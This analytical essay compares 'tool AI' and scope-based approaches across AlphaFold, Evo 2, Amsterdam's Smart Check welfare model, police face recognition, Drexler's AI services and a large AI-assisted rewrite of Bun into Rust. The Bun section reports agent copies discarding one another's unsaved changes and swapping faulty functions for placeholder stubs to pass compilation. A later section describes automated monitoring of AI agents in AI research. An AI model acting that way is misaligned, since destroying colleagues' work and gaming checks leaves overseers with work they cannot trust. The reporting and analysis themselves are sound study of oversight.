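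AlphaFold passes all three tests. It displays a structure and leaves the biologist to decide what to do, so we can infer that it passes Karnofsky's test. Aguirre's own ratings put it far from the combination he fears. Hao says its problem and data meet the scope test, and we can infer that the other items do too. The users are the least tightly scoped item. *Introductory Notes* (2026), in the journal *Dædalus*, reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's database of more than 200 million predicted structures. DeepMind can't know what all of them want the structures for. This matters less than it would for a chatbot, because the correct structure of a protein is the same whoever asks.

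### Designing a protein to order

Baker worked on the reverse problem of choosing a target in the body and designing a protein that binds to it. In principle, a program can use a structure predictor to search for one. It proposes a sequence, predicts its shape, scores the result and tries again, much like the search in Karnofsky's 2011 code. But a chain of only 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, so no computer could try them all. Baker's team adapted diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to suggest promising designs directly.

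The nonprofit Arc Institute developed Evo 2, a DNA model, with partners including Nvidia. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from a "highly curated genomic atlas". According to The Microbiologist, Evo 2 has generated sequences that resemble bacterial genomes and large stretches of yeast chromosomes. Researchers also used it to design DNA with a chosen pattern of accessible regions, which help control whether genes are active. The pattern appeared as planned in mouse and human cells.

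Evo 2 doesn't obviously count as narrow. It works only in biology, but its promoters emphasise its breadth. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Anthony Costa of Nvidia says it "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date". Evo 2 could therefore count as general-purpose under the International AI Safety Report's definition. If Aguirre's regulators judged that it was strong in generality and matched experts across those tasks, its developers, unlike AlphaFold's, would have to register it and submit to audits.

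The scope test is hard to apply to protein design for a different reason. AlphaFold's predictions about natural proteins have right answers that a laboratory can measure, whereas a designed protein is right if it does what the scientist wants. Laboratories can test designs too, though The Microbiologist notes that generated genomes still need extensive experimental work. We can therefore infer that a model that only designs proteins to bind to a chosen target could pass, provided its makers named the users and documented the data. We can also infer that Evo 2 does well on data but fails on task, users and context, because its developers released it for many kinds of research and anyone can download it.

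### The viruses missing from Evo 2's data

To make misuse harder, Evo 2's developers trained it without viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The Microbiologist describes the exclusion this way, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) confirms it. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* describes the excluded viruses as those that infect humans, but the exclusion also covers viruses of crops and livestock. The training data still includes viruses that infect only bacteria, some of which doctors hope to use against infections that resist antibiotics.

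Evo 2's developers wanted the model to do badly on human viruses, so a poor result there is a sign of success. Ethics writers usually curate data for the opposite effect. For Te Hiku Media's recogniser or Khlaaf's skin-cancer classifier, a gap in the data is a fault, and the people missing from it get worse service.

Consent can also be a reason to leave material out, as with the traditional knowledge that Te Hiku holds back. MIRI suggests having a weak AI rewrite medical papers as bare facts, so that a second AI could learn medicine without learning about human psychology or finding out that a wider world exists. The aim would be to stop the second AI from becoming a threat itself, whereas Evo 2's developers worried about what its users might do.

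These aims can conflict. A vaccine researcher needs good predictions about viruses that infect people, and might reasonably call Evo 2's data unrepresentative. Someone judging the data needs to know which aim the developers had in mind, because an omission that is a precaution in one model could be negligence in another.

BioNews reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted for the excluded viruses. This is good evidence that the exclusion affects the released model's output. But the model may still have picked up relevant information from other organisms that its ordinary output doesn't reveal, and modified versions may behave differently. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* sets out to test both possibilities by examining the model's internal numbers as well as its output, and by comparing the model before and after modification.

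The second concern is serious because Evo 2's developers have published everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). They can't take the weights back from people who have copies. Aguirre thinks regulators should assume that people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model. Excluding knowledge from a model is harder to undo than filtering its output, since someone would have to supply what the model lacks, but by Aguirre's standard it isn't a guarantee.

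### When the user is the danger

Karnofsky's test relies on a person to decide whether to act on the output. This provides no protection if that person wants to make a harmful organism. Karnofsky had the same worry about his tool-AGI, but it also applies to biological models that are nowhere near AGI.

A clear specification doesn't remove the risk of deliberate misuse. A government laboratory that wanted to make weapons could define its task precisely, train its staff, choose its data carefully and test every design. It would meet the scope requirements, and the testing would make its work more dangerous. The ethics writers would certainly object, but because the purpose is wrong. Khlaaf's approach is more useful here because assessors could list deliberate misuse as a hazard, though they would struggle to estimate how likely it is.

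Aguirre's exception for virology AI doesn't extend to his liability rules, so the developers of a narrow or passive system could still escape strict liability. His limit on computing power wouldn't restrict a model as small as AlphaFold. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, as he estimates, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20, or one five-millionth of his proposed limit of 10^27.

Tegmark's approach in *The Hopium Wars* fits these models better, because he would set safety standards according to how much harm a tool could do. He points out that governments regulate fentanyl more strictly than hammers, and that the rules for bioengineering work that could cause a pandemic cover development as well as release. Under such a system, regulators would need to know what a model can help someone make, and its autonomy and the number of tasks it does would matter much less.

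Developers can also control who gets a model. Aguirre favours strong restrictions on public release, comparable to those on details of nuclear technology. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) takes a milder approach. The project uses Evo 2 defensively, to look for features relevant to biosecurity in DNA from mixed samples, but its researchers keep their code and data private and review each request for access. Anyone can still download Evo 2 itself. Restricting it from the start would have kept it from some people who might misuse it, but biologists would have had to apply for a tool they can now use freely, and someone would have had to decide which applicants to trust.

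## Welfare fraud scoring and face recognition

Welfare fraud scoring and police face recognition systems each do one job and leave the decision to an official, so they look like tools, and their makers can easily write down what they are for. Critics object to these intended uses, whereas a protein design model becomes dangerous when someone uses it for a purpose its makers didn't want.

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is unusually well documented because the city gave outsiders the model's code and several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025.

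### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the payment may be delayed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes MIT Technology Review's account, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, caseworkers flagged around 7% of people. So out of 1,000 applicants, roughly 70 were investigated, and investigators found no wrongdoing by more than 35 of them.

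The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first look. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases, and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over this in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that a model in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients on things like their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch.

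Smart Check is an "explainable boosting machine". In its simplest form, this kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic of the applicant:

total = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f15(x15)

Here x1 to x15 are the 15 characteristics, each f is a curve the model learns from past cases, and b is a constant. The model converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Because each characteristic contributes separately, an official can see which one raised the score. The characteristics included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

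The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labeled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged 7% of applicants. Amsterdam also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so two of its investigators might disagree about whether the same application deserved a closer look. Te Hiku Media's experts, by contrast, can state exactly how to spell *whakamua*.

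### The council that objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others who represent the people Smart Check would score, did not approve it. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, they used fewer characteristics and dropped age.

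In March 2022 the council nevertheless wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it, but the city went ahead. The council argued that scoring everybody was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Even a perfect model would have to profile 1,000 people to find about 30, so this objection doesn't depend on the error rate.

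### Four measures of fairness

Before using Smart Check on anyone, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
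| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Simple arithmetic connects the measures:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that were wrong

For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. If the city makes the share wrongly flagged equal for both groups, but the model still flags a larger share of one group, then a smaller share of that group's flags must be wrong, so the last row can't be equal too.

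The city chose to make the share of all applicants wrongly flagged the same for every group. It reasoned that a baseless investigation hurts people, and that every group should carry the same burden. This is a moral choice, and another city could reasonably make a different one.

To reach that goal, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the other cases. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western applicants. Afterward, the rates were almost equal. But the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

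The city also measured its own caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they bring in such a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the cases that deserved attention. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch national than a foreigner, so its bias now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'.

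Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra flags to the model's training cases, more than half of which deserved investigation. This made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could simply have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because there were only 1,600 applications.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

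Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept, because many of the complaints about the model also apply to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. They have a point if the only question is who makes fewer unfair mistakes. But the members of the Participation Council didn't want the city to automate the suspicion, and the council's Anke van der Vliet said they had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

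### How Smart Check does on the three tests

In the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city says Smart Check "only advises". One employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, a second investigates it, and a third, from another department, makes the decision. The staff also had training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. Smart Check therefore passes Karnofsky's test. It also passes Aguirre's, provided the employees really examined the cases, because the model is narrow, takes no action and is no better than a caseworker.

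It does nearly as well on the scope test. The city specified the task, the users, the context and the data, and published more about them than most companies would. It was less clear about the expected relation of input to output, because the staff didn't fully agree on what "investigation-worthy" meant. All three verdicts are inferences.

The register entry also shows that people can learn from documentation such as datasheets and model cards which data a model used and still get the wrong idea of how well it worked. The entry lists Smart Check's data, marks the model as out of use, and was edited as recently as September 2025. But it still includes the claims that the model picks out cases better than staff and treats most groups more equally, which the pilot contradicted.

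### Gender Shades

Face recognition has a longer record of tests for bias. The best known, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was then at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru was at Microsoft.

They first looked at two standard collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A product could score well on these collections and still fail badly on darker faces. So they made their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their share of women in parliament and for their range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and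 Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. The products made these errors in spring 2017:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistently good and the parliament included many people of each skin type. The pattern stayed the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

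These figures show how often products from 2017 misjudged a person's gender. Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task, so 34.7% should not be quoted as the error rate of police face recognition. For police systems, Buolamwini and Gebru cited separate research, which found that those used in the United States were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. They also warned that a confident but wrong match from security video could lead to a false accusation.

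The gender classification products also had a scope problem. Their makers didn't disclose the training data or explain whether "male" and "female" referred to biological sex or gender identity, so even this very narrow task lacked a clear definition of a right answer.

### Arrests after a match

Police usually start with a picture of an unknown suspect and search a database for similar faces. The best programs have become much more accurate since 2018, especially on clear photographs, but searching a larger database still produces more false matches. If a program wrongly matches two strangers with probability f, a search of N strangers' photographs produces about N × f false matches. American police networks already held the faces of at least 117 million people when Buolamwini and Gebru wrote. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a million, searching that many faces would wrongly match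 about 117 people.

A better face recognition program doesn't make it easier for an officer to check a match. If the culprit isn't in the database, a good program will find the innocent person who looks most like the culprit, and an officer who compares the two photographs by eye may feel sure the match is right. Evidence of another kind, such as where the person was at the time of the crime, is much more useful.

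Several people have gone to jail because police didn't look for such evidence, or didn't believe it. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the arrest of a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but they rejected his alibi because of a face match. He was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. That count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police made or how many mistakes went unnoticed.

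TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes the case of Lipps, a 50-year-old whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville who lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter under a court order. Payne blames both faulty use of face recognition and police investigations that lacked rigour.

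Alain Vizcay Osorio's case is the most directly relevant to Karnofsky's test. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him over a fraudulent check, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, a match was only a lead under the department's own policy. That policy is close to Karnofsky's checklist, because the program suggests a name and a person decides what to do. Osorio says the detective relied on the match alone, but the detective denies wrongdoing.

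In November 2026 a federal judge let the lawsuit go ahead. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. If so, the system had two human checks, the detective and whoever issued the warrant, and the second failed because the first left out relevant information. The program would still count as a tool under Karnofsky's test, but we could at least identify what went wrong using Aguirre's requirement that people be deeply involved in key decisions.

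### Does it work, and should it exist?

Most of these complaints so far are that a system works badly. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors, argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers often discuss how to make a system ethical without first asking whether it does its job or brings any benefit. The paper uses case studies to sort the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

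It is practical to ask first whether a system works, because a regulator can act against one that doesn't, as with any faulty product, without settling a dispute about justice. Amsterdam deserves credit for asking this about Smart Check. Its pilot showed that the system was no better than a caseworker at choosing cases, which was reason enough to stop, whatever one thinks of profiling welfare applicants.

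Better engineering can resolve a complaint that is only about errors. Developers could respond to Gender Shades by collecting more photographs of darker-skinned women. That might make matters worse for someone who objects to surveillance, because a camera network that recognises everyone correctly can track everyone at a protest. Raji and her co-authors describe attention to functionality as a necessary first step, which leaves room for the objection to surveillance.

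Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, made both objections to Smart Check. On performance, he warned that reweighting the data by nationality could leave a hidden bias against, say, migrant women in certain postcodes. He also told reporters that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", and questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it fundamentally cannot predict. His claim that the task is impossible doesn't quite fit Smart Check, which looked for errors in applications that people had already sent in. The question of whether the city had the right to score those applications remains.

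De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model might use much the same data and the same kind of mathematics. It would get the same results as Smart Check on Karnofsky's and Aguirre's tests, and it could do equally well on the scope test. The two systems would differ in how the city treated the people they identified.

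Gebru draws a similar line within computer vision, her own speciality. She gives plant recognition and tumour detection as good examples of specific tools, and lists surveillance, face recognition and gait recognition (identifying people by how they walk) among the field's "bad things". In The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?*, she says AI should consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems". But the bad things she lists are specific tasks too, so her examples suggest that a good scope is not enough, though she doesn't draw that conclusion herself.

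She told Fortune (2022) that developers should involve communities usually at the margins, and that sometimes a system "should not be built". She counted city bans on face recognition among the few wins. But she gives no general rule for telling which systems should not be built, and it isn't clear whether she would object to a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face.

Scope still helps with that decision, because people can only judge a purpose that someone has stated. The Participation Council could object to Smart Check because the city had told it what the model would do. If comparing faces is just one of a general model's thousands of abilities, the people affected by face recognition may never have been asked about it.

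### An omission or a division of labour?

Aguirre would leave harmful uses of tools like these to existing law, extended where necessary. The Kentucky ruling supports this approach, because the judge applied a constitutional protection much older than AI. Aguirre's plan is meant to prevent the loss of human control, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not settling welfare policy.

But the law was slow. Osorio had already been in jail, and Dillon joined the lawsuit about three years after his arrest. Victims also have to find out that a face match led to the arrest, and then persuade a court that the officer isn't immune. Amsterdam carried out the data protection and human rights assessments but still ran a live pilot over the Participation Council's objection. New laws can fill some of these gaps. A committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches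 in arrest warrants. Such a law is the kind of extension Aguirre's approach needs.

His own rules would do little here. Smart Check appears to be weak in autonomy, generality and capability, so it would need no approval before training or release. Police face recognition may be strong in capability, in which case regulators could ask for a safety case, depending on its risk and use. The rules therefore demand less of Smart Check partly because it isn't good at its job. That makes sense if the danger is a machine that people can't control. It makes less sense to an applicant whom the model has wrongly flagged. (These classifications are inferences.)

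Leaving such systems to other laws is reasonable if "tool AI" is only meant to prevent loss of control. It becomes an omission when someone proposes tools as what society should build, because a citywide network of face-recognising cameras could qualify. Police would firmly control the network, even though the people it films would have no control over it. The scope test has the same gap, which the ethics writers fill by separately judging whether the purpose is legitimate.

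It isn't settled who should decide what counts as justified profiling. Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said they were "being informed" when she thought they should have debated it. She sees justified profiling as a question for politics or ethics, and "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

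## Drexler's AI services and today's coding agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that developers could reach even superhuman general ability by combining many AI systems that each do a specific task, an approach he calls "comprehensive AI services". For example, a city could use one model to sort its post, another to translate letters and a third to plan bus routes, and together they would do far more than any one of them. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the report as a series of online documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to safety researchers who pictured advanced AI as a single powerful agent.

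### What a service is

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Drexler writes that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text. The system may need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry to translate difficult texts. But if developers train it for both quality and efficiency, he expects it to use that knowledge only for translating, since computation spent on anything else would be wasted.

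Drexler also separates learning from doing. People learn while they work, but developers can train a system, stop the training and release a version that never changes. He compares such a system to a brilliant problem-solver who can no longer form new memories. A fixed version is easier to test than one that keeps changing. Developers can still pool the experience of thousands of copies, such as those running driverless cars, and use it to train the next version.

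Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. In his scheme, a group of development services provides this ability. One discusses the client's needs, and others design the product, criticise the design, build it, test it and later upgrade it. Someone who needed a translator from Tigrinya to Dutch could order one, and the services that built it would not change.

Drexler reasons that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Progress could then become extremely fast without any single machine improving itself. Developers could use the same services to build a self-modifying agent, but they wouldn't need one to keep progress going.

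### How close services come to scope

Drexler is closer to the ethics writers than Karnofsky, Aguirre or Bengio is. He wants stable products with specific purposes, partly because developers can test them thoroughly before release. Gebru and Torres make nearly the same argument for defined tasks. A translation service, for example, has a clear task, a known relation between input and output, and a client.

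We can infer that Drexler's translator would meet the scope test on task and on input and output, and could meet it on users and context, but would fail on data, because he suggests training it on "indefinitely large and broad text corpora", which nobody could look through. He holds that a system can keep to its task without limits on its knowledge, and even without a formal specification of the task. MIRI, by contrast, would limit what a medical AI knows. Aguirre gives Drexler some support in a footnote to Keep The Future Human, noting that driving is nominally a narrow task but takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably.

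A larger difference is what the services are for. Gebru and Torres want the field to stop trying to build a machine for everything, while Drexler wants everything such a machine could offer, delivered as separate services. He expects these to include aircraft design and theorem proving, but also computer hacking and military strategy. Each could have a clear specification. But Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to a system whose purpose was clear, and nothing in Drexler's model would let a similar council refuse a service.

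### Objections and replies

One of the objections Drexler answers is that competition will force people to hand their decisions to machines, much as Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools. Drexler accepts this for "tactical" decisions, where a delay of seconds can lose a battle or a trade. He thinks strategic decisions are different because speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options, so leaders would have little reason to give up their authority.

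This is plausible for generals and chief executives, but a lot of work falls between the two categories. Rewriting a large program takes days, so a person could in principle approve each step, but customers hand over the whole job anyway.

Another objection is that human oversight would slow AI research, so the least careful developers would win. Drexler replies that basic research, such as the search for better training algorithms, needs relatively little human guidance to be safe. Applications need a lot, but he regards this guidance as part of making a good product, since developers have to find out what people want.

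Neural networks are also hard to understand, but Drexler thinks a system made of them can still be transparent because engineers can control a component without reading its internal numbers. They can decide what information it receives, how much computing power it gets, which other components it can contact and whether it can change. These controls are useful against a component that might pursue a hidden plan, but they do less to prevent ordinary mistakes. For example, a transcriber can add a drug that nobody mentioned while using only the connections its engineers gave it.

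Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act, that AI services could help bad actors, and that they could make dangerous agents easier to build. But he expects powerful services to come first, so that a well-prepared world could use AI security services to contain any dangerous agents that followed. His argument depends on that order, and general agents are already on sale while the superhuman security services he describes are still a proposal.

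Recent developments also count against Drexler's account. He expected different services to run on largely distinct systems, or at least thought developers could easily build them that way, but today one general model translates, proves theorems and writes software. This doesn't undermine his point about broad knowledge, but companies have found it easier to sell one model for many tasks than to build many products.

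### Do bounded parts make a bounded whole?

Aguirre cites Drexler's model when he proposes "composite systems", which combine several AI components with ordinary software. Some components might be too complex to understand, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. People would monitor how the components work together, and the components would communicate in terms people can follow, even if another format were more efficient. Aguirre admits that this could take more engineering than training one huge network, but he expects limits on computing power to make composite systems the practical choice.

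His own rules imply that regulators would have to judge the assembled system. A composite that is strong in generality and capability would fall into his tier for two properties, even if no component did. If its owner then added a loop that let it work for days without supervision, it would move into the top tier, although every component was the same as before. (Both classifications are inferences.)

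Gebru's federation of language organisations also combines narrow tools, but the tools work side by side. The federation can do only what its members' tools can do, so in this case combining bounded tools does produce a bounded system.

An error in one tool can spread when its output becomes another tool's input. Suppose a hospital connects a speech recogniser to a translator, and the translator to a program that orders drugs. During a pause in speech, the recogniser outputs the name of a drug that nobody mentioned. The translator renders the name correctly, and the ordering program confirms that the dose is normal and places the order. The patient gets the wrong drug even though the translator and the ordering program both did what their makers specified.

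The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty services need 50 individual tests, but they can form 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 chains of three, counting those that repeat a service. Most of these would be useless, and engineers can forbid any connection they haven't tested. This is the best argument for composite systems, since a single network has no such connections to inspect, but it holds only while there are few enough services and connections to test.

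Drexler's list of services is open-ended, because one of the services develops new ones. Each service can have a fixed budget and a deadline while the range of tasks keeps growing. He also recognises that a whole can have aims that its parts lack. Seeking power would only hinder a translation service, but he thinks organisations that use AI services would naturally pursue it. A company could give a thousand services a bounded job each and use the results to dominate its market. Drexler treats this as a problem of how people choose to use AI. Aguirre worries about it too, and suggests publicly owned AI, as well as assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

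### A defined task without a defined system

In 2026 developers often give a bounded job to a general model instead of building a bounded service. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large job of this kind. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, in the programming language Zig. Zig requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. The language Rust rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

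Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for around $165,000 at public prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has a reason to present the work favorably, but he gives an unusually full account of what went wrong.

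The task was well defined. The input was the Zig code, and the output had to be Rust code that behaved the same way. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. They make nearly 1.4 million checks on one operating system. He skipped or deleted no tests, and he accepted the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically one copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections. Drexler recommends the same arrangement of proposers and critics, but he also wants the services to be diverse. Here the same general model filled every role, so the critics may have overlooked some of the same faults as the copy that wrote the code.

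The copies also did things unrelated to translation. About two minutes into the first full run, some of them began using commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, and they disrupted one another's work, so Sumner forbade the commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some faulty functions with placeholders, which compile but don't do the job. He told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

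A conventional program for converting Zig into Rust might have made many translation errors, but it couldn't have thrown away a colleague's work, because it would have had no command for doing so. Giving Claude a defined task did not make it a defined system in this sense. The tests checked whether the finished code was right but didn't limit what Claude could do along the way, so Sumner had to set those limits himself through instructions, separate working folders and operating-system controls.

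The task definition also had gaps. Sumner counts 19 known faults in the new version that the old one didn't have, all since fixed. In one, a line of Zig carried out a step and checked the result, but the similar-looking line of Rust is removed from the version that users get, so that version skipped the step. Another fault cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

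The three tests give different results for this job. Claude fails Karnofsky's because no person decided on each change. At its fastest it wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read. Sumner read some of the code, watched for problems, corrected the process and made the final decision to merge. Claude's work here, like its work on Clark's website, suggests that it belongs in or near Aguirre's top tier. The job meets the scope test on task, input and output, users and context, but the model fails on data. These verdicts are all inferences. Khlaaf's method of assessing one use at a time would suit the job well, provided the assessors listed what the model could do to the computer as well as to the code.

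### AI research as a narrow job

Bun's tests could catch most mistakes, and most of the damage from mistakes would have stayed inside one program. Research on AI models can be just as specialised, but its results affect everything people later do with those models.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale for AI's share of the research runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction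 while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely alone.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's part in it. If Claude overestimated its own contribution, the total would be too high. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for overestimation to explain, at least if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

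Outsiders have also examined the company's research. AP (2026) reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates the risks of advanced models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

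Drexler got much of this right. He predicted that AI research would become automated task by task, before any machine could redesign itself alone. Anthropic's 378 kinds of task look like the research services he described. But he expected specialised tools to do much of the work, while at Anthropic one general model takes part in nearly all of it.

The model that customers use also helps to build its successor, which weakens Drexler's separation of research from applications. A fault in the model could affect both its customers and its successor. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that, if AI fully took over its own development, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". Part of the separation remains, since developers can still fix each version before release and people can still decide whether to release it.

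The scope test gives little warning of this danger. A research agent that only looks for cheaper ways to train language models could have a precise task, expert users, documented data and a measurable result. It could pass on every item, and its success would make a general model more powerful. MIRI would object to the knowledge such an agent needs, because an AI that understands programming and machine learning knows much of what it would need to improve itself. (These are inferences.)

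Anthropic's figures on oversight also show how hard it would be to meet Aguirre's demand that people be closely involved. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people get the 50 or so with the highest priority. People therefore see roughly one flagged conversation in 2,000, and the rest of the oversight depends on software, including how well it ranks the cases.

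### Mitchell's limit on autonomy

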